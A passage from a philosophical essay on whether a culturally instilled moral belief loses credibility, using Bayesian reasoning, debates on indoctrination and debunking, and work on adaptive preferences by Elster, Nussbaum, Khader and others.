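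What matters is whether the upbringing was more likely to produce the belief if the belief is true than if it is false. Let p be the probability that someone would give the belief after setting aside the fact that he holds it. Let a be the chance that his culture would instil it if it is true, and b the chance that his culture would instil it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is true, given that he holds it, is

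pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a moral belief has a 0.5 probability of being true before we learn that someone holds it. If his culture would instil the belief with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, the probability after we learn that he holds it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, so his holding it is no evidence. If his culture would instil it with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. His upbringing is then some evidence for the belief, though much less than most people's certainty about their morals would suggest. The probability falls below 0.5 only if his culture is more likely to instil the belief when it is false than when it is true. With 0.3 when true and 0.6 when false, for example, it drops to one third.

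If a man is 95 percent sure of something, and learns that his certainty came entirely from an upbringing that had a 90 percent chance of instilling the belief whether or not it was true, he has to return to the level of confidence his other reasons support. He may lose nearly all his confidence without gaining any reason to believe the opposite.

Moral beliefs fit the formula a little awkwardly, because although anyone can imagine Maine having a different capital, it is hard to imagine a world just like this one except that cruelty is fine. It is better to read a and b as expressing uncertainty about whether correct teachings had any advantage over incorrect ones, given what is known about how the culture arrived at them.

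A taught belief can be connected to the truth even if the pupil never hears a reason for it, as when children learn arithmetic by rote. Sher points out that teachers choose those sums because there are good reasons to accept them, so the sums are far more likely to be taught if they are true than if they are false. The Chinese textbooks in the study by Cantoni and colleagues are a mixed case. The government would have had trouble inventing the village elections they described, so that claim was also more likely to be taught if true. The difference is smaller for the conclusion that China is democratic, because the government would have encouraged it whether or not it was correct.

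### Whether the worry is only about disagreement

Some philosophers think the cause of a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, quote Roger White's diagnosis that Cohen's discovery about the origin of his belief is beside the point. White thinks Cohen should be bothered instead that very smart, well-informed philosophers disagree with him. Disagreement is a reason for doubt in ordinary cases, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two siblings who remember the family piano in different rooms. If White is right, telling someone "you only believe that because of where you grew up" gives them a reason for doubt only by pointing out that other people disagree.

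The worry can survive when nobody disagrees, which is an obvious difficulty for explaining it by disagreement. White considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that disagreement still explains why. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends this position, the Disagreement Hypothesis, against the same difficulty. He argues that opponents can count even when they don't exist, if their absence is arbitrary. This is plausible, since a plague that wiped out the Callatiae before Darius held his meeting would not have given the Greeks any better reason to burn their dead fathers.

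Vavova replies that disagreement and suspicious origins often occur together but are distinct. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, no one would disagree, but people who discovered the brainwashing would still have strong reason to distrust their beliefs. In Vavova's view, disagreement and suspicious origins are both evidence of error, but they tend to indicate different kinds. When two people add up a bill differently, one has probably made a slip. A difference that follows upbringing suggests a more systematic error.

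A defender of the Disagreement Hypothesis could say that the people whom the dictator prevented from dissenting are arbitrarily absent opponents. But the reason for counting them is that brainwashing is a bad way to form beliefs, and according to the hypothesis, this kind of causal information adds nothing. Vavova's argument therefore seems stronger. This matters particularly for communities that have taught all their members the same thing, because they have no internal disagreement to alert them to a possible error.

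### Good reason to think oneself mistaken

Vavova herself proposes that people must adjust their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it.

In an imaginary experiment, subjects watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy relieves the suffering of chronically ill old people. One subject finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. She then gets an email explaining that half the videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing. The experimenters won't tell her which group she was in. She cannot reason that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have been in the group that saw no cues. The experimenter, who also believes in pet therapy,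 need not worry. Someone may have tampered with the experimenter's judgement too, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the subject has evidence that puts the chance at 50 percent.

The formula shows roughly how much the subject should revise her confidence. Suppose people who see no cues judge such data correctly 90 percent of the time, people who see them always believe in the therapy, and the subject had no opinion beforehand. Without the email, she could be 90 percent confident that the therapy works. Given the email, the chance that she would believe in the therapy is 0.95 if it works and 0.55 if it doesn't, so her confidence should fall to about 63 percent.

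Cohen's real situation is much like hers. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind about that. If there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction, one of the schools was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He could have kept his belief if he had known, say, that Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, so that Harvard students were more likely to be following a guru. His reason for trusting Oxford would then have had nothing to do with the distinction itself.

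The Athenian is in a similar position if there is a fact about which funeral is right. Leaving aside his own view of funerals, he has no reason to think that Greek parents know more about the matter than Callatian parents. A non-objectivist may deny that there is such a fact, and then neither the Greeks nor the Callatians need be mistaken.

White fears that requirements of this kind lead to general scepticism, because nobody can step outside all her beliefs and check them. Vavova avoids this by requiring people to revise only if they have independent reason to think themselves unreliable, without also requiring independent reason to think themselves reliable. If someone's whole outlook rested on a single belief, setting it aside would leave her nothing to evaluate it with, so the principle would not require her to revise it.

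Vavova's principle is rather lenient towards fanatics. A person whose every opinion depends on one doctrine need not reconsider, while a more open-minded neighbour with some independent standards must. Someone who never inquires into her schooling also has less evidence against herself than someone who does. The principle is plausible as an account of what people should do once they have evidence of error, but it needs to be combined with some obligation to look for it.

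### Standards learned early

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) offers the best defence of people who keep the beliefs they grew up with. It begins from permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists with the same fossils disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call most of them irrational. It is also hard to believe that concluding that all ravens are black becomes rational at some exact number of black ravens, such as 28. On Schoenfield's version, what a person should believe depends partly on her standards for weighing evidence, and more than one set of standards is reasonable.

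Suppose a woman who grew up in a religious community believes in God after long thought about the arguments. She then discovers that if she had grown up elsewhere, she would have rejected those arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield assumes that both conclusions are rational on the evidence. If so, she would have reached a rational belief in either place, and the discovery gives her no reason to suspect that she reasoned badly.

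She might still suspect that her belief is false. Schoenfield replies that a rule requiring people to give up a belief for this reason would rule out too much. A perfectly rational man alone in a cave, with no community, might reason his way to belief in God while knowing that the evidence also permits atheism. If he set aside his reasoning, he couldn't say how likely he was to reach the truth either. The rule would therefore forbid belief whenever the evidence permits more than one view, even without irrelevant influences, so a permissivist has to reject it.

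This challenges the use of the formula, because p is assessed with the person's own reasoning set aside, and Schoenfield denies that she has to set it aside. The formula still correctly measures how strongly the bare fact that she believes something supports its truth. Whether she may also keep relying on her arguments depends on whether permissivism is true and whether her case is a permissive one.

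Schoenfield adds that beliefs from childhood are often safer than later ones. Cohen already had a settled way of thinking when he arrived at Oxford, so his new belief may have conflicted with it without his noticing. A belief learned early has usually shaped the beliefs around it, so conflict is less likely. But the absence of conflict shows only that a person's beliefs fit together. Many Germans learned antisemitism early, at school in the 1930s, and it presumably came to fit well with their other beliefs. Schoenfield could answer that their case was never permissive, since no reasonable standards would have led from the evidence to those beliefs. That seems right, but then the safety of early beliefs depends on whether the community taught reasonable standards, which is what a person who worries about her upbringing wants to know.

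### Indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson think most of this discussion misses what people usually mean by the accusation. They imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s, who preaches against votes for women. His aunt once introduced him to a feminist book and he sympathised with it, but his seminary teachers reprimanded him for this, and his community later encouraged his opposition. When his aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he grew up, she means that people trained him to hold this belief in a way that made him bad at questioning it, not just that the belief is an accident of birth.

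DiPaolo and Simpson suggest five practices that are typical of indoctrination:

- discouraging critical questions;
- treating belief as a matter of loyalty to the group;
- teaching pupils to trust those who agree and distrust those who don't;
- attaching pride to acceptance and shame to rejection;
- repeating the doctrine far more than learning it requires.

A school can do these things to varying degrees, and nobody has to intend the result. A parent who frightens a toddler away from a hot stove is not indoctrinating her in the harmful sense, because she is too young to follow the reasons and nothing stops her from understanding them later. Distrust of outsiders is particularly effective because it leads people to dismiss counterevidence before they encounter it. DiPaolo and Simpson cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a racist community where a child who met an obviously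 brilliant black person might be told that the person must have white ancestry. Buchanan moved away at eighteen and came to see that the worldview his family had taught him rested on false beliefs.

They also claim that indoctrination is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones, and they think people of every creed should agree. A Christian, for instance, will think that most indoctrination in the world leads to Jewish, Islamic or atheist worldviews, and so to falsehood. They compare learning that one's belief came from indoctrination to learning that a surprising headline came from a satirical newspaper. The reader should then think the headline is probably false, rather than merely ignore it.

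Comparing indoctrination to a satirical newspaper goes too far. Suppose there are ten incompatible creeds, each drilled into the children of one community regardless of its truth. At most one creed is correct, so at least nine of the communities teach a false one. But being taught a creed this way gives a child no evidence against it. Its probability stays the same, about one in ten if nothing else favours any of them. A satirical newspaper is different because its writers pick stories for being untrue. Indoctrination would resemble it if people used these methods mainly for doctrines that could not win by argument, which is plausible but needs to be shown. DiPaolo and Simpson say that their case for revision would survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable, and they are right, because going from near certainty to one in ten is enough of a revision for their argument.

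The argument also applies only to beliefs on which the creeds disagree. Nearly all of them presumably teach children not to murder or steal, and the falsity of most creeds is no reason to doubt the teachings they share.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Ernest can reply that his aunt supports votes for women because she read a certain book and moved in certain circles, so she should be no more confident than he is. The same reply could be made to a liberal who believes in tolerance because people at her university did, and to a philosopher whose teachers taught him to worry about the origins of beliefs.

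McKenna accepts this symmetry for one kind of belief. Psychologists have found that Americans' opinions on politically charged scientific questions follow their political identity. In a 2017 survey, 97 percent of liberal Democrats thought global warming was happening, compared with 42 percent of conservative Republicans. The reports of the US National Academy of Sciences support the left on this question. But people on the left also tend to deny that scientists agree there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, which the Academy's reports contradict. Each side thinks most scientists share its view on whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns are effective, but the Academy found that the evidence supported no conclusion. Believing what one's political group believes is therefore not a reliable way to get such questions right. McKenna concludes that a liberal who accepts global warming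 because her political group does, and learns this about herself, should be less confident of it, even though it is true.

The lower confidence is warranted only for her, and only until she finds a better basis for the belief. It is not evidence about the climate. On the scientific questions, she can find a better basis by checking what the Academy concluded, though McKenna warns that politics also influences people's impressions of what the experts think. Ethics has no comparable academy, so people have to examine moral beliefs using other moral beliefs.

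An argument that discredited all of those at once would defeat itself, and Kumar and May give another reason why such sweeping arguments fail. A debunking argument needs an empirical premise, that certain beliefs rest mainly on some process, and a normative premise, that the process is a bad guide to what is right. When the argument covers a great many beliefs, one of these premises usually fails. The order in which people hear moral dilemmas is plainly irrelevant to the right answer, but in most experiments it changes their answers only slightly or not at all. Evolution has influenced moral beliefs far more, but its products include concern for others' suffering and a sense of fairness, which are clearly relevant to morality.

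This dilemma also fits culture as a whole, though Kumar and May do not apply it that way. Upbringing is a main source of moral beliefs, and it is too varied to be called a bad guide in general. They give the example of a parent who punishes a child whenever the parent gets angry. Although this sounds like a hopeless method of moral education, the child will learn something about right and wrong if the parent mostly gets angry about lying, cheating and hitting people.

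They recommend selective debunking instead, because psychologists are good at finding out why people judge two similar cases differently but bad at finding the cause of a whole class of beliefs. Suppose Frank condemns dog fighting but not factory farming, only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not. Familiarity is morally irrelevant here, so he has no good reason for the distinction, and consistency requires him to condemn both or neither. If he has more independent reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming acceptable, he should condemn factory farming too.

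The method works for the Athenian too. If he respects cremation and despises the Callatian rite only because he grew up with cremation, he should judge them alike. The method doesn't settle whether he should respect both or neither. It also depends on the normative premise that familiarity doesn't matter, and somebody taught him that too. Kumar and May accept that the premise has to be more plausible than the belief under attack. The premise surely meets that condition in the case of funerals.

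Selective debunking is also an answer to Ernest. His aunt's views have a history, but as far as we know from the story, nobody punished her for reading the other side. Anyone can compare the two histories without first deciding whether women should vote. The comparison might also count against liberals' beliefs. A university department whose students learn that only bad people hold conservative opinions is doing two or three of the things on DiPaolo and Simpson's list. DiPaolo and Simpson deny that exposing students to other worldviews is itself a form of indoctrination, which seems right, but universities do more than expose students to worldviews.

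### Whether convergence shows moral learning

Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) offers a more ambitious defence of liberal beliefs, based on the direction in which values have moved over the past few centuries. Societies in most of the world abolished slavery, gave women the vote, gave up judicial torture and stopped admiring wars of conquest. Huemer calls this trend liberal, meaning that it favours the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Genetic evolution is much too slow to have caused it, and if culture merely drifted, different societies should have drifted in different directions. Huemer argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people have slowly been discovering this.

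In terms of the formula, Huemer argues that a is larger than b for liberal beliefs, because societies were more likely to converge on them if they are true. The weak point in this argument is that societies may have been likely to converge on them anyway. In Bisin and Verdier's model, any view with a lasting advantage in transmission takes over, whatever the source of the advantage. Liberal states have been rich and powerful, they won the largest wars of the twentieth century, and many of the world's elites studied at their universities. These advantages could have spread liberal values even if there were no moral truth to discover.

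Jeroen Hopster gives a reply of this kind in *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020). He attributes moral convergence to socialisation, economic and technological convergence, lessons from history, pressure to treat like cases alike, and the usefulness of shared norms to societies that increasingly have to cooperate. None of these explanations requires moral facts independent of what people think.

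The number of countries that have changed is also poor evidence, because they did not change independently. They trade and negotiate with one another and read one another's work, so their agreement is less impressive than if each had reached the same view alone. The trend can reverse, too. German schools in the 1930s and the new Chinese textbooks both moved pupils away from liberal opinions, so the direction depends at least partly on who runs the schools.

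However, some of Hopster's explanations are kinds of learning. Defenders of racial slavery relied on false claims about natural differences between people, and defenders of an all-male electorate relied on false claims about women's minds. Societies that dropped these practices after the claims were discredited were responding to evidence and correcting an inconsistency, much as Frank does. Their new beliefs therefore have a better origin than the old ones, whether or not realism is true. This argument gives less support to liberal positions that never depended on such corrections, such as those on how to weigh a person's freedom against duties to parents. Wealth and imitation may explain much of the convergence on those positions.

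### Which beliefs lose support

Nobody has measured a and b for any moral belief, so figures can only be rough. But we can still say which beliefs a cultural origin could discredit most.

Convictions that one local custom is decent and another disgusting are the most vulnerable when only strong feeling supports them. Other cultures produce the opposite feeling just as reliably, and no one has suggested how correct funeral customs would be more likely to be taught than incorrect ones. Here a and b are about equal, so confidence should fall to the level that other reasons support. Confidence in beliefs acquired through indoctrination should fall as far, or further if mainly bad doctrines need such methods. Racial beliefs like those in the German survey are even less credible, because direct evidence contradicts the factual claims behind them.

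Views about authority, loyalty, purity and personal freedom probably lose a moderate amount of credibility because of their cultural origin. Upbringing strongly influences these views, but it also passes on experience of what happens when people neglect the values behind them. Someone who thought her own view 90 percent likely, and now sees an even chance that her community would have taught it regardless of its merits, is in roughly the same position as the woman who bought the puppy, and could reasonably lower her confidence to about 60 or 65 percent. A permissivist may remain more confident than that if she has good grounds for thinking her standards reasonable.

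Cultural origin hardly discredits the disapproval of unprovoked harm, because a child would learn it almost anywhere. Its near-universality does not prove it correct, since a and b could both be close to 1. But anyone who wants to discredit it needs an argument about human nature in general, and that argument faces Kumar and May's dilemma.

The Athenian can therefore largely keep his belief that a son should honour his dead father, because the Callatiae would have taught it to him as well. He should give up most of his certainty that burning is the only honourable way to do it, unless he can find a reason for it that a Callatian would also have to take seriously.

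## Wants that have adapted to what is available

The Athenian can ask how likely his belief that cremation is the only honourable funeral is to be true, but many of his wants can't be true or false. If he would rather live in the city than on a farm, learning that he got his tastes from his parents won't make farm life suit him any better. Someone could therefore accept every doubt that upbringing raises about moral beliefs and still think that the best test of a society is whether its members get what they want.

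### The case for taking wants as given

The economist John Harsanyi defended this test in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. His principle of preference autonomy says that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He reached it partly by rejecting two alternatives. He rejected the hedonist view that a person's good is pleasure, because someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to enjoy it. The philosopher G. E. Moore judged a person's good by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people plainly want other things too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

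Harsanyi excluded wants that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and he corrected for mistaken beliefs. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A, and that is the preference that counts. The standard is still something Ron himself wants. Similarly, Harsanyi thought that the only way to learn whether a drug addict would be better off giving up the drug is to find out what the addict concludes after careful thought.

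The main attraction of preference autonomy is that it rules out paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Vita (2000), in *Individual preferences and social justice*, rejects the principle but illustrates its appeal. An official has one basket of goods and two people in similar circumstances, one of whom tends to drink and might trade the basket for alcohol. The principle forbids the official to favour the other person on the ground that temperance is a better preference than drunkenness. The Australian ban on the South Fore's funeral meals shows how little officials may understand about a custom they overrule.

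Vita suspects that Harsanyi's correction reintroduces paternalism, since a policymaker can always claim that the preferences he likes are people's true ones. The danger seems small when the correction is about a factual matter, such as which drug cures pneumonia, but it grows when nobody can identify a fact that the person has got wrong.

### The fox and the grapes

In the same collection, Jon Elster calls a want of that kind an adaptive preference, meaning one that changed because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster points out that, for a utilitarian, keeping the grapes from this fox causes no loss of welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

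Suppose someone could score the fox's satisfaction from 0 to 10.

| | Fox gets the grapes | Fox goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 9 | 3 |
| After adapting | 4 | 7 |

At first, keeping the grapes from him counts as a loss of 6 points. After he adapts, it counts as a gain of 3, although neither the grapes nor the height of the vine has changed. Suppose there is only one bunch, and a second fox has always been able to reach the grapes and still loves them. Giving the bunch to the second fox produces a total of 9 + 7 = 16, while giving it to the first produces 4 + 3 = 7, so the measure favors the fox who has always had access to the grapes.

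Harsanyi could reply that the fox, like Ron, has made a factual mistake. That is true in the French version of the fable, where the fox wrongly thinks the grapes are unripe, but Elster means a change of taste. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, in which case he has misjudged the situation. But if he comes to feel that the top job isn't worth having, his taste has changed, and there may be no fact that would change it back. Harsanyi also refused to count preferences that rest on self-deception, but a fox who really has lost his taste for grapes is not deceiving himself about what he likes now.

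The utilitarian can also compare scores across the two rows. The fox who wanted grapes and got them scored 9 and the adapted fox without them scores 7, so there is a loss of 2 after all. Elster accepts that utilitarians can make this comparison if they add up amounts of satisfaction, but not if they use only people's rankings. He then describes a case in which amounts also mislead. In it, British villagers score 6 before the Industrial Revolution. Industry makes them richer, but their wants grow faster than their incomes, so they score 5. They would hate to return to village life, which would now score only 2. Rankings can't settle which way of life is better, because people in each prefer the one they have. By amounts, the village is better by 6 to 5, which implies that Britain should not have industrialised.

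Elster finds that unacceptable. He thinks that gaining wants of one's own, not shaped by scarcity, can be worth some dissatisfaction, and that nobody would want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. A committed utilitarian may just disagree, and Elster admits a gap in his argument, because the frustration might come from inflated expectations, which a utilitarian could dismiss as irrational. His book *Sour Grapes* also makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on how much autonomy is worth. If wants adapted without limit, every policy would end up satisfying them, so they could not help anyone choose between policies.

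### Adaptation, learning and contentment

Nearly everyone's wants respond to circumstances, and most of this is harmless. Learning is one example. Elster discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but prefers it once he lives there. Moving back to the farm will probably restore his old preference if he has only got used to the city, but it won't if he has learned what city life is like. Elster treats this as a rough test of learning, since addictions are also hard to reverse. He would give more weight to the preferences of people who know both ways of life. But if the labourer simply comes to prefer wherever he lives, his preference doesn't help in deciding where he should live.

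Deliberate character planning also differs from adaptation. A fox who sets out to develop a taste for lower-hanging fruit knows what he is doing and why, whereas adaptation happens without his awareness. Elster thinks that people who plan tend to learn to appreciate what they can have, while people who adapt tend to disparage what they can't have, often more than they need to. He also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, in which somebody else sets out to change what people want.

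Elster's account treats ordinary contentment rather harshly. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defends giving up a desire because it has little chance of success and is making one miserable, as the Stoics and Epicureans recommended. Someone who burns old photographs after a break-up and tells himself to get on with life is doing a much less disciplined version of this. Unlike the fox, he needn't form a false opinion of what he has lost. Breakey also distinguishes this from resignation, in which people learn that nothing they do helps, or that their happiness doesn't matter. They keep their desires but stop acting on them, and they are not content.

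Breakey borrows an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who notes that most people who wished as children that they could fly have got over it and are better off. Their changed wish is an adaptive preference by any literal definition, so a critic of adaptive preferences needs some way to tell it from the troubling ones.

### Testing the process or the content

One approach is to examine how the want arose, and Elster offers two checks. First, if someone wants a thing and knows he is free to refuse it, a lack of alternatives did not produce the want. Second, losing an option may make a person indifferent between things he used to rank, or make him rank things he was indifferent between, but it should not reverse his ranking. Elster imagines a free civilian who thinks it would be better to be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to prefer being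 a guard even to being free. The fox in the table fails the second check, but a fox who had merely stopped caring about grapes would pass.

Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explains why. The lack of a conscious decision can't be enough, because nobody decides to be hungry. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because the real explanation of the preference works only while the person is unaware of it. Jessica Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* gives the example of a woman who loses interest in becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She rejects his view that women aren't cut out for science, so if she saw that it had caused her to lose interest, it could no longer explain her preference, and she would have to find another reason or reconsider.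 By contrast, someone who gave up science for lack of talent could learn that this was the reason and still be happy in another career.

This test misses people whose whole outlook fits their situation. Begon describes a woman who has absorbed a complete set of beliefs about women's proper place, and so accepts having no part in politics. She would give those beliefs as her reason and stand by them, so the influence on her is not hidden. Sen and Williams mention a similar difficulty, that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom.

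Amartya Sen and Nussbaum therefore look mainly at what people have come to accept. Sen's examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who take pleasure in small mercies. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." Anyone who measured the village's welfare by counting complaints would have concluded that the programme had made things worse.

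Nussbaum knows that critics accuse such programmes of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was proper. Her best evidence against this is that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back. They had lived both ways, so their later view has the advantage Elster gives to preferences formed through learning. Dirty water and lack of food also damage health whether or not anyone minds. What the women felt beforehand is less certain, since Nussbaum spoke to them after the programme had arrived.

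She concludes that existing preferences are a bad basis for a constitution and instead proposes a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do and be. Testing wants by their content requires somebody to decide which contents are bad, and people who disagree may find their sincere convictions treated as damage. The philosopher Serene Khader tries to reduce this risk by combining the two approaches. Begon reports that Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it is incompatible with the person's basic well-being, arose under unjust conditions, and would disappear if she had better conditions or information. An oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango doesn't qualify, and neither does a comfortable person's taste for dangerous sports.

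### Whether deprived people's wants have changed

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that most of Nussbaum's examples are not adaptive preferences. One of them is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She never protested, because she knew that this was how things were and would remain. In Baber's view, people like her are taking the best option they have, and don't prefer it to better ones. Choosing a low wage over no wage doesn't show how someone ranks a low wage against a fair one. Preference utilitarians can therefore easily explain why Jayamma is badly off, since she isn't getting what she would prefer. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues on this basis that Khader's criticism of utilitarianism rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

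This seems right about Jayamma's silence, which is not a preference for low pay. It fits less well with Nussbaum's impression that Jayamma didn't see the arrangement as wrong, or with the women who didn't know they were malnourished. Baber can say that they too would have preferred something better if they had known about it. But then the standard is what people would want if they had other options and knew about them, and we can't learn that from their choices or their reported satisfaction.

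Vita describes a boy in northeastern Brazil who has to work and so can't go to school. He and his parents may well rank more income above schooling, and a planner who takes that ranking as given will try to raise his income. Vita would ask what would have to change in the boy's life for education to become important to the family. On Baber's reading, their wants may not need to change. They might already prefer school with enough income over work without school, but nobody has offered them that.

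Khader shares some of Baber's caution. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she warns against "psychologizing the structural", or mistaking people's choices for their considered preferences when they are only making the best of a bad situation. She also warns against overlooking trade-offs that circumstances impose. In an example from Begon, a woman may choose genital cutting because she needs it to marry, and needs marriage for economic security and social standing. She may understand her position perfectly well. Trying to correct her thinking would be insulting and useless, because the problem is that she has no other way to support herself.

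Khader has a related objection to process tests, which she thinks assume, without evidence, that deprived people reflect less on what they do than everyone else. Begon replies that nearly everyone has some preferences with hidden causes, so finding one in a poor woman doesn't single her out as a defective agent. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice the preferences that development workers examine are usually those of poor women.

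### Whether adaptation is the real problem

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if these preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. A child who gives up hoping to fly and a wife who gives up hoping for a husband who doesn't beat her have both adapted, but only the wife's case is worrying. She would be just as badly off if she had never hoped for anything better, so the bad outcome seems enough to explain why her case is worrying.

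People can adapt to bad conditions, so a person's saying that she is content doesn't settle whether her conditions are decent. Suppose that 80 percent of people in decent conditions say they are satisfied, and that only 20 percent of people in bad conditions say so before they adapt. If an observer starts with even odds, a report of satisfaction raises the probability that conditions are decent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If adaptation raises the second figure to 70 percent, the probability is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53, so the report provides almost no evidence. That doesn't show that conditions are bad, just as the cultural origin of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A critic who thinks that conditions are bad has to show it in some other way, such as by measuring malnutrition.

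In this reply, wants are evidence of what is good for people. Harsanyi instead treated them as the criterion of what is good, which raises a different problem. The fox has had two sets of preferences, one for getting the grapes and one for going without, and the principle of preference autonomy doesn't determine which should count.

### What disabled people report

The evidence on disability shows how easily people can misapply the idea of adaptation. Begon writes that, according to a growing body of research, disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Researchers call this the "disability paradox" because it surprises many people without disabilities, who regard becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them. Some might explain the finding away by saying that disabled people have adapted, but Begon warns that dismissing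 the testimony of people who already suffer injustice can be a further injustice. She also cites Elizabeth Barnes's argument that when people misapply the concept of adaptation, they entrench the prejudices they started with.

The ratings alone can't show who is right, because they would be high whether disabled people had adapted to a misfortune or disability were not much of a misfortune. It is more informative to look at what people do when the alternative becomes available. Breakey observes that people who have come to dislike something they can't have usually stop disliking it once they can have it. According to Begon, many disabled people refuse cures they are offered, which the fox would not do. This is suggestive but not decisive, since "many" is not a rate, and people may refuse a treatment because it is risky or because they have built a life around their condition. But non-disabled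 people are not much better placed to judge, since most of them have never lived with the conditions they dread.

Begon proposes that we stop asking whether a preference is adaptive in general, because the same preference can be a good guide to a person's well-being and a bad guide to what justice requires, or the other way round. A disabled student may decide against university because the available ones are inaccessible and unwelcoming. Her decision is rational and probably best for her as things stand, but universities can't cite it as proof that they owe her nothing. By contrast, a deaf person might prefer a life without music because of influences she would reject if she knew about them. Begon sees no injustice for the state to correct in that case if she has access to other kinds of aesthetic experience.

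### Discounting a want without overriding a person

Adaptation is a good reason to discount a want when the person would probably drop it if the missing option became available, and when somebody is using the want to defend the absence of that option. The first condition excludes the preferences of disabled people who have turned down a cure they could safely have had. The second excludes giving up on flying, since nobody is denying people the ability to fly. The reason is weaker if the person has tried the alternative or would endorse the preference on reflection, which is the test Breakey takes from the philosopher Donald Bruckner. But the woman who accepts having no part in politics would easily pass Bruckner's test, so reflection should count for more in people who know something of another way of living.

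Discounting a want means giving it less weight when judging an institution. Overriding a person means stopping her from acting on the want, which needs a much stronger justification. A labour inspector can decide that Jayamma's silence does not justify the kiln's pay scale and still let her choose whether to work there. Breakey imagines a woman called Amy whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. The preference has a terrible history, but she now loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, answers the charge of paternalism in a similar way. She argues that governments should make people able to do certain things and let them choose whether to do them. On this view, a person who can eat but decides to fast is no cause for concern, unlike a person who is starving.

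The distinction doesn't fully answer the paternalism objection. New options cost money that people might have wanted to spend on something else, and some require compulsion. If Brazil makes the boy go to school, it overrides his parents and perhaps him, and it has to defend this by appealing to his interests as a future adult. Even without compulsion, people lose a way of being heard if officials dismiss every expression of contentment as adaptation.

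Officials can reduce that drawback by asking people whether they would keep what they have if they could have a particular alternative, and by letting them try it where possible. Elster suggests a similar policy of experiments that would let people learn about other ways of living without committing themselves. This would work well for clean water or a new pay scale. It would work less well for schooling or marriage, which can change what people want so much that they can no longer compare the alternatives as they would have at the start.

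## Why a community's approval cannot certify itself

Schooling can change the wants by which people judge it, so it is a hard case for the view that preferences are the criterion of what is good. In its simplest form, that view holds that X is good for a community if and only if the community prefers X. Suppose that "the community prefers X" means that most members prefer X, based on their actual preferences, without Harsanyi's correction for mistaken beliefs.

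### What follows from the thesis

If majority preference determines what is good for a community, the community can't be mistaken about what is good for it. No discovery could show that a custom most members prefer isn't good for them, unless it also changed their preferences. The South Fore's funeral meals, which spread kuru, would have been good for them throughout the epidemic as long as most of them approved. Counting only informed preferences would avoid this result, but it wouldn't help with preferences that don't rest on a factual mistake.

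The thesis also implies that critics of an accepted custom are wrong until most people agree with them. Suppose 70 percent of a village approves of beating disobedient children, and one villager says the practice is not good for the village. According to the thesis, she is wrong, but she becomes right if she wins over enough neighbours to bring approval down to 49 percent. Those neighbours can't have been persuaded by seeing that she was right, because she was wrong until they changed their minds.

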